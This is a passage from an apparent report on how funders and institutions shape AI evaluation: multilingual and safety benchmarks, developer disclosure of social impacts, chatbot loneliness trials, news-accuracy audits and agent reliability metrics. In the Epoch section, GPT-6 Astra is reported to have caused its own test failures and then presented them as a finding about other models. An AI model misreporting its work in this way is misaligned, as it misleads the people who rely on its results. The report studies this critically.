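The two tests contain different tasks, so the smaller gap for GPT-4.1 doesn't show how much progress OpenAI made. Some of the English scores on AfroBench-Lite also look wrong. Llama 4 got 11.2% on the English MMLU questions, far below what guessing would give, and GPT-4.1 did much worse at English reading comprehension than the small Gemma 2 9B. Perhaps the marking program failed to recognise some correct answers. If so, the English averages are too low and the real gaps may be larger.

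Azime and colleagues published these comparisons in October 2026, when GPT-4.1 was about a year and a half old and OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra. The gap may have narrowed since GPT-4.1. Such delays are a drawback of depending on occasional grants.

Text shortages probably explain much of the gap. Azime and colleagues compared how much text each of the 14 languages had in a large web dataset with GPT-4o's performance in that language relative to English. The rank correlation was 0.85 for identifying topics and 0.64 for translation, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. They are cautious about the result because it covers so few languages. It may help explain why models do badly in Wolof, but it doesn't address why few people test them in that language.

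### Translating a test or writing a new one

Translation is the usual way to make a multilingual test. MMMLU was the only multilingual benchmark among the 15 that developers highlighted most in 2025. OpenAI made it by having professional translators put the questions in MMLU into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. Baack and colleagues found MMMLU in 24.5% of the announcements they analysed. It ranked 8th in popularity among Western developers and 45th among Chinese ones.

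Translating a test makes scores comparable across languages because the questions are the same. But the questions still reflect what the original writers thought important. *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, an opinion article by Deshmukh (2026), gives the example of India, where studies have found that language models reproduce stereotypes about caste and religion that Western fairness tests capture poorly. If an American test checks only for assumptions about race, even a perfect Hindi translation would contain no questions about caste.

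IrokoBench avoided some of these problems by translating only five MMLU subjects that Adelani and colleagues considered culturally neutral, such as elementary mathematics and international law. Many of the others were too hard to translate because African schools teach them only in English or French. The narrow selection makes comparisons between languages fairer, but the benchmark can't measure knowledge particular to the places where people speak them. The translations may also keep traces of English phrasing, and Adelani and colleagues would have preferred texts that speakers had written in each language.

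*SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025) uses questions from Southeast Asia instead. On SeaBench, nine models averaged 20% lower on safety questions than on science and mathematics, their best category. The researchers suspect that developers train models to avoid harmful answers mostly in the models' main languages. The American government programmes also used local material, including telephone conversations and reports of real disasters, because they were meant to produce systems that could handle what people there said and wrote.

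### How many speakers a multilingual test leaves out

According to Fiscus and Chen, the world has over 7,000 languages, and more than 300 of them have over a million speakers. These figures are from 2013, but they are good enough for a rough estimate of how much a multilingual test covers.

| Test | Languages | Share of 7,000 languages | Languages with over a million speakers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
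| MMMLU, with the English original | 15 | 0.2% | At least 285 |
| Belebele | 122 | 1.7% | At least 178 |
| FLORES-200 | about 200 | 2.9% | At least 100 |

The last column is a minimum because it assumes that every language in the test has more than a million speakers. If the 285 languages missing from MMMLU had a million speakers each, and nobody spoke two of them, their speakers would make up about 3.5% of the world's population. The true share is much higher because the missing languages include Vietnamese, Turkish and Tamil, each with tens of millions of speakers. FLORES-200 covers slightly fewer languages than its name suggests because it counts Central Kanuri and Tamasheq twice, once for each of two scripts.

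The share of people left out is still far smaller than the share of languages left out, because a few languages have hundreds of millions of speakers. Many people who speak a smaller language also know a larger one. A Wolof speaker who writes to a chatbot in French may get a good answer, but people who know only Wolof can't do that.

### Safety tests outside English

Safety testing has a similar imbalance. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were only in English. Only 31 covered any other language, and several of the best known of these focus on European languages.

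Recent results are mixed on how much this matters. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares models' safety scores on English prompts with their scores on a set in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both, and the other 12 models scored 0.03 lower on average on the four-language set. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, 0.12. Because English prompts make up a quarter of the four-language set, that model's drop on the other three languages alone was about 0.16.

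*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found a more alarming result in 12 South Asian languages spoken by over 1.2 billion people. Judgments of whether a model responded safely to the same prompt agreed across all the languages in only 12.8% of cases. But agreement among 12 languages is a demanding standard. If the judgment in each language independently matched the usual one 84% of the time, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time (0.84¹² ≈ 0.12).

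Both findings can be right. An average score can stay the same if a model becomes safer on some prompts and less safe on others when the language changes, while a measure of agreement counts every such change. AIR-BENCH Live also covers few languages, so its small average drop may not apply to languages with much less text.

Researchers still make many of the new tests by translation. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) combines translated safety and mathematics tests in one process. Earlier multilingual mathematics benchmarks used translations of AIME 2024 and MATH, so popular English tests have spread to other languages along with their choice of subject.

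### Too few annotators, too little text, or too little money?

The gap may have causes other than funders' interests, such as too few people who can write and check tests in a language or too little text to build them from. LORELEI is a useful check on these two explanations because DARPA paid for much the same materials in one language after another.

The Linguistic Data Consortium wanted Hausa speakers to mark every mention of a person, place or organisation in 25,000 words, but it found too few annotators and completed only 13,000. When it offered translation work in ten languages on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, it got good results only in Spanish, Arabic and Russian. It then turned to other platforms and professional translators. Across the programme it used more than 250 native speakers, and it met its annotation targets for all seven surprise languages.

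Text was also scarce in some languages. Of the 24 training languages, only Wolof fell below the target of 2 million words. Among the surprise languages, Tigrinya and Oromo had too little text with an existing English translation, and much of what the consortium found for the others was religious. These shortages affected training material more than tests, because the test for each surprise language needed only 200,000 words, of which translators had to put 75,000 into English.

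Funding may not work for every language as it did for DARPA, whose programme chose only languages that most speakers regularly read and write, and that had enough digital text and native speakers for each test. IARPA's Babel programme partly addressed the lack of written text by recording conversations to create its own data, but somebody still had to transcribe them, which is harder when a language has no standard spelling.

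Shortages of people and text therefore explain why funders found some languages easier to include than others, but they explain much less about when tests appeared and stopped. Tamil annotators, for example, were still available when Babel ended. The tests also differ in ways that fit the funders' needs, with speech search for intelligence analysts, disaster reports for emergency planners and translation in every direction for a company with users around the world.

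IrokoBench has no languages from the Nilo-Saharan, Austronesian or Khoisan groups, partly because Adelani and colleagues lacked either contact with professional translators or the money to pay them. A larger budget would cover the translators' pay and would probably help with finding them. For each language the benchmark does cover, they recruited a coordinator and asked that person to find translators.

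## Effects on society: who measures them, and for how long

With a larger budget, translators could probably produce tests in many of the missing languages within months. Studies of how AI changes people's jobs, schooling or friendships can't go that fast, because the changes may take years. Developers often publish little even about social harms they could check before release, such as biased output.

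### What developers publish

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected the documents that developers published with 186 model releases, along with 248 later sources such as research papers and leaderboards. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources, developers testing only their own models produced 17, and developers testing their own models alongside rivals' produced 20. An earlier survey, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, covered only 14 models and recorded risk testing in broad categories.

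Reuel and colleagues scored the sources from 0 to 3 on seven subjects. A developer got 0 for publishing no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. In the final version of the study, from 2026, developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The scores measure only the detail of the reporting, so a badly designed test with a full description could earn a 3.

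| Subject | Release reports with nothing on it | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

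The last column counts each tested model separately, so an outside study of ten models adds ten results.

The way the team found its sources explains part of the difference in scores. It searched for outside papers using terms such as "toxic", "fairness" and "carbon", so nearly every paper it found contained the kind of test it was looking for. A paper on toxic language did not get a 0 for ignoring privacy, but developers' release reports got a 0 for every subject they left out, which accounts for 873 of their 1,302 scores. When developers covered a subject at release, they averaged about 1.7, and counting only those cases makes the gap between developers and outsiders about half as wide.

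The omissions still matter to a buyer who relies on the release report. But outsiders' high average score doesn't mean they cover these subjects well, because the team did not lower their scores for models and subjects they never tested. Most outside tests covered American models, followed by Chinese ones. No outsider tested anything about labellers' working conditions, which only the companies that hire the labellers can fully document.

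Developers' reporting on bias and environmental costs has declined. The four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 1.5 for reporting on bias and 2.25 for reporting on environmental costs. The 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 0.32 and 0.27. In the next quarter, the average for bias rose to 1.09, while the environmental average fell to 0.18. One or two companies can swing the average in a quarter with few releases, so comparing a company with its own past is safer. Meta reported thoroughly on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

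Some information comes out only after a model's release. For example, OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing it, when many people had already chosen to use it.

### Why developers leave things out

The researchers also interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked for companies, two for nonprofits, two for universities and one for a civil society organisation. The interviews are more direct evidence of motive than most of what is known about AI funding.

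An interviewee who works on model design at an American company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company considers bias to a reasonable extent but plays it down because of the political climate. An interviewee at a Canadian company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

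These answers need some caution because the researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, and five company employees can't speak for the whole industry. The interview guide also had interviewers show people the charts of declining reporting before asking about the decline, so the interviewees were explaining a pattern they had just been shown. Still, the remark about politics fits the timing. A few months earlier, the American government had cancelled research grants on diversity and misinformation, and British ministers had ruled out bias as a subject for their testing institute.

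Other interviewees blamed the difficulty of evaluation. One said that most of the seven subjects had no meaningful evaluations and that designing new ones was "incredibly time consuming". Reuel and colleagues accept this explanation for privacy and for labellers' working conditions, where reliable methods are lacking. They reject it for environmental costs, because developers used to report them. Emissions can be hard to measure because they depend on the data centre's location, which some cloud companies won't disclose, but this can't easily explain a fall from 2.25 to 0.18 in three years.

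Both explanations apply to sensitive content, the subject that developers cover most. An interviewee at a startup said that it was easier to define and measure than other subjects. An academic said that companies fear for their reputations if a chatbot produces something toxic, and worry less about bias. Outside evaluators have no product's reputation to protect, yet about half of their results concern sensitive content too, which suggests that ease of measurement is a large part of the reason. The search terms may have inflated this share, since the team used five for sensitive content and only two or three for most other subjects.

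All seven subjects concern a model or the work of building and running it. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on trust, inequality, employment and the concentration of power because these depend on how people use a system after release. Even this broad survey therefore doesn't cover most of what people usually mean by AI's effects on society.

### Why a benchmark can't measure slow effects

Suppose translators in a city start losing work to AI. A benchmark can show that a model translates well, but not whether agencies dropped their translators, whether pay fell for those who stayed, or whether the others found new jobs. Finding that out requires a panel study, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, preferably starting before the change.

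A panel alone can mislead, because people's lives change for many reasons. Researchers therefore add a comparison group that did not use the AI system, or used it less, and subtract that group's change from the users' change:

effect = (users after − users before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before).

If loneliness scores fall by three points over a summer among both AI users and non-users, the estimated effect of AI use is zero. The estimate is most reliable when researchers assign people to the groups at random, since people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

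Records of what people actually did also help, since people may misjudge their own use. These studies are slower than benchmarks because they need repeated measurement, a comparison group and usage records. A developer can run a benchmark on a new model in a few days without involving any users.

Effects can also change from week to week. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people had seven short conversations with a chatbot over three weeks, and as they went on they grew less attracted to it and told it less about themselves. In *Tailored to you* (2026), which used a more recent chatbot, participants felt closer to it and disclosed more over successive sessions. Better chatbots may explain the difference. A single session would not have shown either trend.

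### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials of this kind. Seven authors were at the MIT Media Lab and four were at OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

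The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned each person to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything at all, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

After four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and had less contact with others. But they chose how long to chat, and loneliness may have led them to chat more.

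Participants in the trial also used the chatbot very little, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

The comparison between versions of ChatGPT is sounder, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. After allowing for time spent, people with either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent at the end than people who typed. The advantage faded among heavier users. These results can help a company decide how its chatbot should sound, but the trial could not show whether people would be better off without the chatbot.

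### Two weeks without AI, and a year with companions

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took the opposite approach and paid people to stop using AI. They recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and they checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

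Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported, but they did not report better moods or work more or less. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Two weeks after the experiment, the former abstainers were still less lonely.

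The effect is small and the evidence for it is not strong. The researchers recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the size of the one they found, and a study that reports a much smaller effect than it was designed to detect is more likely to have overestimated it. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, though the researchers got similar results when they adjusted for dropouts. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. The study also excluded anyone too attached to AI to give it up for $40 a week.

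The follow-up shows why usage records matter. Former abstainers reported spending much less time with AI than the comparison group. In the ChatGPT records that participants shared, the difference was in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance.

The study received money from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the National Science Foundation and an OpenAI grant for mental health research, which helped to pay participants. Zhao and colleagues had chosen to study ChatGPT before they received OpenAI's money, and they report that the company had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. Their account is more credible because the result is unflattering to OpenAI.

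Neither trial lasted long enough to show the effects of years of use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), from several of the same researchers as the two-week trial, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, twice, about a year apart. Its main finding is that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. The participants chose for themselves whether to use companions, so the finding is a correlation over time, and unhappy people may be more likely to keep using them.

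Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the people who dropped out, but any such correction depends on assumptions about why they left. If the same proportion returned after another year, about 160 people would remain.

### Who pays for studies of learning

Plans to measure AI's effects are more ambitious in education. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reported in March that no longitudinal study had shown the effects of generative AI on learning, although a few studies had found gains in short-term recall. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* similarly criticizes most research for relying on narrow measures such as test scores. The company has worked with Estonia's University of Tartu and a Stanford research group to build tools for tracking students over time.

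In Estonia, the University of Tartu is working with Stanford and OpenAI on a large trial of how an AI app affects students across the national programme, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. Researchers will combine standardised tests with students' chat logs and track motivation, persistence and study habits. A government that introduces AI in most of its schools is well placed to ask for such logs, but it may find it hard to keep any students away from AI for comparison. By March 2026, 71% of teachers had activated the premium AI accounts that the programme offered in 99% of upper secondary schools.

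OpenAI's interest in learning fits what the company interviewee told Reuel and colleagues, since evidence that students benefit would help sell AI to schools. The company is also close to the researchers. Stanford SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* describes the Tartu team presenting its work at OpenAI's headquarters. This relationship gives the developer some say over which effects researchers can study, though it doesn't make the results unreliable, and a trial that uses students' logs may be impossible without the developer.

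The mental health grant is harder to explain as marketing. Another company interviewee said that firms also run evaluations to reduce their risk, and a company may prefer to learn about a harm before a court or regulator does.

### What the foundations pay for

Developers hold the best data on how people use their products, and outsiders can get only a little of it, by asking volunteers to share their records. Governments have paid for some studies of real use, such as NIST's ARIA pilot, but their testing institutes now concentrate on security. Foundations are the remaining source of funding, and several large ones have said that AI's effects on society are their main concern.

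Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla, have formed a coalition called Humanity AI. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* sets out a five-year plan covering democracy, education, culture, work and security. These subjects are close to the ones Reuel and colleagues had to leave out. The $500 million is 250 times what Open Philanthropy paid out through its 2023 impacts call.

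So far the coalition's shared fund has paid for little measurement. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million for the fund's first grantees. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, mostly for policy work, advocacy, journalism and the arts. The largest award, $3 million, supports a project to bring people together in libraries to discuss how they want to have a say over AI. The list includes some research, such as AI Now's work on accountability, but no panel study or randomised trial.

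The other $10 million went into an open call in September 2026. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers $75,000 to $1 million for projects of up to three years in education, work or culture. Communities affected by AI have to set the goals and lead the work. Eligible projects include audits of whether AI systems work as intended and evaluations that focus on overlooked communities. A union, for example, could apply to test the software that schedules its members' shifts. But the call excludes projects that are "primarily about research" without advancing community leadership and action.

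A university team that wanted to follow 2,000 office workers for three years would therefore probably be ineligible, even though the length and perhaps the budget would suit such a study. Open Philanthropy's 2023 benchmark call would also have excluded the study, although the two funders have very different concerns.

Humanity AI's choice is defensible. A foundation that already believes AI threatens workers may see more value in helping them negotiate than in spending three years documenting the damage. The shared fund's $18 million is under 4% of the planned total, and the partner foundations also make their own grants, some of which reach researchers. MacArthur, for example, helps fund one of Reuel's co-authors.

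The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, has made a similar choice with more money. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 American nonprofits that provide community services, arts or local journalism. Recipients could spend the money on studying AI's effects, but the foundation doesn't ask them to. An earlier round in 2025 was the same size.

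### Would more money help?

Some of these effects might go unmeasured whoever funded the research, because detecting a small effect takes a lot of people. By a standard rule of thumb, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 16/d² people in each, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 needs about 180 people per group, and an effect of 0.1 needs about 1,600. If only 37% stayed for a year, researchers would have to recruit more than 8,600 people to finish with 1,600 in each group. Questioning people before and after, as in the two-week trial, reduces the number needed but doesn't solve the problem of dropout.

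The technology also changes during the study. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, and by late 2026 OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. A five-year study would follow people through many models, so it would measure the effect of living with AI in general more than that of any one product. Those results may be what a government needs, but they would be of little use to a developer choosing between two designs.

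Some effects also reach people who don't use AI. A translator who avoids chatbots can lose work to a rival who uses them, and AI-written posts can change a debate for everyone who reads it. In such cases non-users can't serve as an unaffected comparison group, so researchers would have to compare whole towns, industries or countries, which rarely differ only in their use of AI.

These difficulties explain why nobody has a precise answer about jobs or public debate, but not why there are so few simpler studies. If every participant in the two-week trial had completed it and followed the rules, the researchers would have paid them about $40,000 in total, less than a tenth of the estimated labour cost of OpenAI's GDPval benchmark. Paying 306 people $40 a week to avoid AI for a year would cost about $640,000. Perhaps few people would accept, but the sum is within the range that Open Philanthropy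 offered for a single agent benchmark in 2023. A panel that only surveys people, without restricting their AI use, would be cheaper.

The supply of researchers may be a tighter limit than money. Computer scientists can publish a benchmark within months, but a panel study may produce no results for years, longer than a doctoral student can easily wait. A grant of three years or more would make waiting easier, but few of the programmes here offer one for research alone.

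Delaying studies of AI's effects on society can make them harder or impossible to do. A funder that passes over a hacking benchmark this year can pay for it next year, but nobody will be able to go back and survey a generation of students before they had chatbots. Zhao and colleagues point out that people who don't use AI are becoming scarce, which makes it harder to study what happens when someone starts. Asking users to stop is only a partial substitute, since a person who gives up AI for two weeks after three years of use may differ from someone who never started. For example, skills that have faded through disuse might not return in two weeks.

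## Everyday reliability: who pays to count ordinary mistakes

Few benchmarks count everyday mistakes, though a tester can often spot them the same day, which makes them easier to study than slow effects on society. People also worry about them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people around the world, who mentioned unreliability more often than any other concern about AI.

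One possible reason is that no single user gains enough from a test to pay for it, as Esposito and Zhang's reasoning suggests. If so, we should expect tests where one organisation bears a large share of the cost, and those tests should mostly cover the errors that hurt it.

### Broadcasters and the news

Public broadcasters can lose their audience's trust when an AI assistant garbles the news, because the assistant often cites them as its source. In a BBC survey, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of the news contained errors. The BBC published its tests of four assistants in February 2025, then ran a larger study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU published the results as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

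Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, took part. In late May and early June 2025, each asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, chosen from questions audiences had asked. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and "editorialization", which means adding a slant that the cited source doesn't have.

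They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raises the overall figure a lot; the other three assistants together had significant issues in about 34% of their answers. Gemini's main problem was sourcing, though, and all four assistants did about equally badly on accuracy, with significant issues in 18–22% of answers.

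Many of the errors came from out-of-date information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in at least one answer, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which had kept changing, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

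The broadcasters' own interests explain why this study exists better than ease of scoring does. Rating the answers took more than 450 hours, even if a journalist spent only ten minutes on each. The broadcasters' interests also explain the choice of languages. The study covers Lithuanian because Lithuania's public broadcaster participated, and it omits Hindi and Swahili, which have far more speakers, because no broadcaster that works mainly in those languages took part.

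The same interests are a reason to treat the results with some caution. Journalists judged how assistants treated their own employers' work, and the EBU used the findings to campaign for more control over how AI companies use news content. The testers also asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Few ordinary users would add that instruction, and it may have produced more sourcing errors than usual. But some errors, such as naming the wrong pope, would count as mistakes no matter who marked the answers.

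The BBC's share of the data gives a rough idea of progress. Its journalists found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers in the first study and 37% of 237 answers in the second. The improvement may be larger than it looks, because the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first study and free versions in the second. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance in samples of this size.

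After the international study, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no second international round seems to have followed. The EBU called for tighter rules on AI at a United Nations event in Geneva in July 2026, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures. According to the same article, 10% of respondents in a Reuters Institute survey now used AI chatbots for news.

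One participant, the American broadcaster NPR, ran a different test in 2026. With NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, it wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. The test doesn't show whether chatbots had improved since the EBU study, because questions about false stories that fact-checkers have already covered are easier to answer correctly than questions about today's news.

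### Succeeding eight times out of eight

Sierra sells AI agents that handle customer service for other companies. If an agent refunds the wrong order, the client loses money and may stop using Sierra. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes the test Sierra built for such agents, with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

In each task, a language model plays a customer whose instructions the agent can't see. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, the customer wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to know both amounts. The agent has to ask questions, look up the order, follow the shop's written policy and update its database correctly. Yao and colleagues wrote the instructions so that only one final state of the database is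 correct. A program can then compare the final database with the correct one and check that the agent told the customer the right amounts.

Sierra's test also measures whether an agent succeeds every time. Yao and colleagues call the score pass^k, the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent has succeeded in c of n attempts at a task, they estimate its score on that task as

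C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With nine successes in ten attempts and k = 2, it is 36/45, or 0.8.

When an agent has the same chance p of success on every attempt at every task, pass^k is simply p to the power k. High success rates then shrink quickly over eight attempts:

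| Chance of success on one attempt | Chance of succeeding on all eight |
|---|---|
| 99% | 92% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 80% | 17% |

To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, an agent would need to succeed about 98.7% of the time.

An average success rate doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of attempts. One always completes the same 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other ten, while the other has a 90% chance on every task. The first agent would complete 90% of tasks on all eight of eight attempts, and the second would complete about 43%. A company could use the first agent safely by sending those ten kinds of request to a person. It couldn't do this with the second because it wouldn't know in advance which customers would get the wrong refund.

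Real agents fall between these extremes. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models when Sierra released the test, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt. If its chance had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts at a task only 2% of the time (0.61⁸ ≈ 0.02). Its actual rate was about 25%, so it must have succeeded reliably on some tasks and rarely on others.

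Programmers more often use a score called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This makes sense for code, because a programmer can run eight attempts and keep one that passes the tests, but it doesn't suit a task like rebooking an airline passenger, where the airline can't try eight times and keep the best result. Cost is another reason tests seldom require repeated success, since every extra attempt adds to a computing bill that is already high for agents.

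Sierra's commercial interest explains why it wanted a test of consistency, but ease of scoring also influenced what it built. Yao and colleagues chose shops and airlines partly because the data and rules were easy to invent, and they left medicine, tax and law for later. Despite careful design, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks had faults such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, according to a later finding that Rabanser and colleagues cite.

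Other researchers have since corrected the tasks and reused the scoring. *SEATauBench* (2026) adapts the customer-service tasks to low-resource Southeast Asian languages. It divides the score for repeated success by the score for a single attempt, so an agent that always repeats its successes gets 1. Sierra had no obvious need for a test in these languages, but its published code made it cheaper for others to build one.

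### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton University, made the most thorough attempt to measure agent reliability in 2026. They borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where engineers must show how a system fails as well as how often it works. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA, the set of general-assistant tasks, and on the 26 airline tasks in Sierra's test that other researchers had verified. They measured four qualities:

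- consistency, by running each task five times;
- robustness, by rewording the instructions, changing data formats and making tools fail with a probability of 20%;
- predictability, by asking the agent how confident it was and comparing the answer with the result;
- safety, by using a language model to look for broken rules, such as a refund without an identity check, and to rate the harm.

They averaged the first three into one reliability score and reported safety separately, so that good behaviour on most tasks could not hide a rare disaster.

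Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed at a task they had completed on another attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the request, for example by asking to "end my plan" rather than "cancel my subscription". The newest models broke fewer rules and judged their own chances of success better on average, but on GAIA they were no better than older models at telling which of their answers were wrong.

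The finding is less discouraging than it sounds, partly because of how the team measures consistency. A task on which an agent succeeds with frequency p scores (2p − 1)². An agent that improves from never completing a hard task to completing it half the time therefore drops from a perfect 1 to 0. Most models also already scored near the maximum for handling tool failures and changes of format, so those two scores had little room to rise. Customers care about the total number of mistakes, which falls as accuracy rises even if the reliability score stays flat.

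But the score can differ between agents with the same accuracy. Of the two agents in the earlier example with 90% success, the predictable one would score 1 for consistency and the other 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency matters most when nobody checks an agent's work. A customer-service agent's refund, for example, takes effect at once. Programmers review what a coding assistant writes, which has let these tools spread despite their errors. That review may be another reason why buyers of coding tools have paid so little attention to reliability, although programmers still lose time when they check bad code.

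The study's funding is evidence that philanthropists will sometimes pay to count errors even when they don't bear the losses. Besides Princeton's own funds, the money came from Schmidt Sciences and from Coefficient Giving, the safety philanthropy whose 2023 call focused much more on whether agents could do difficult things than on how often they failed. OpenAI and Google gave free computing. Philanthropists may fund this work because an unreliable agent is also a safety problem when it acts on its own. The study covers only two benchmarks and used one set of software around the models for each, so other agents might behave differently.

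### An employer's own standard

Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, has tested whether AI could do its employees' work. The first round, in October 2026, gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

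The 65% figure doesn't mean that an employer could have used that share of the work as it stood, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the tasks if a person had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of the tested models' answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models. A supervisor would have had to repeat much of the work to avoid publishing a false result.

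Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Again, no model met Epoch's employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Even the two models that led Epoch's index of benchmark scores fell short.

The lack of any passes is partly due to the design. Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always look too hard for them.

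Epoch is harmed by bad work in its own office, so it fits the pattern of organisations that pay to count the errors that hurt them. But publishing benchmarks is also its business, which makes its motive less clear than a broadcaster's. Its test resembles OpenAI's GDPval, but GDPval's judges say which of two pieces of work they prefer, while Epoch's staff say whether they would accept the work at all. Epoch's question is more useful to a manager deciding whether to rely on an AI system, though the answer covers only one small research organisation.

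### A fact-checker asks the same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has gone further than the broadcasters in one respect, by asking chatbots the same questions every day. In an initial trial, several models repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online, both before and after Full Fact had published articles on the subject (Full Fact, 2026).

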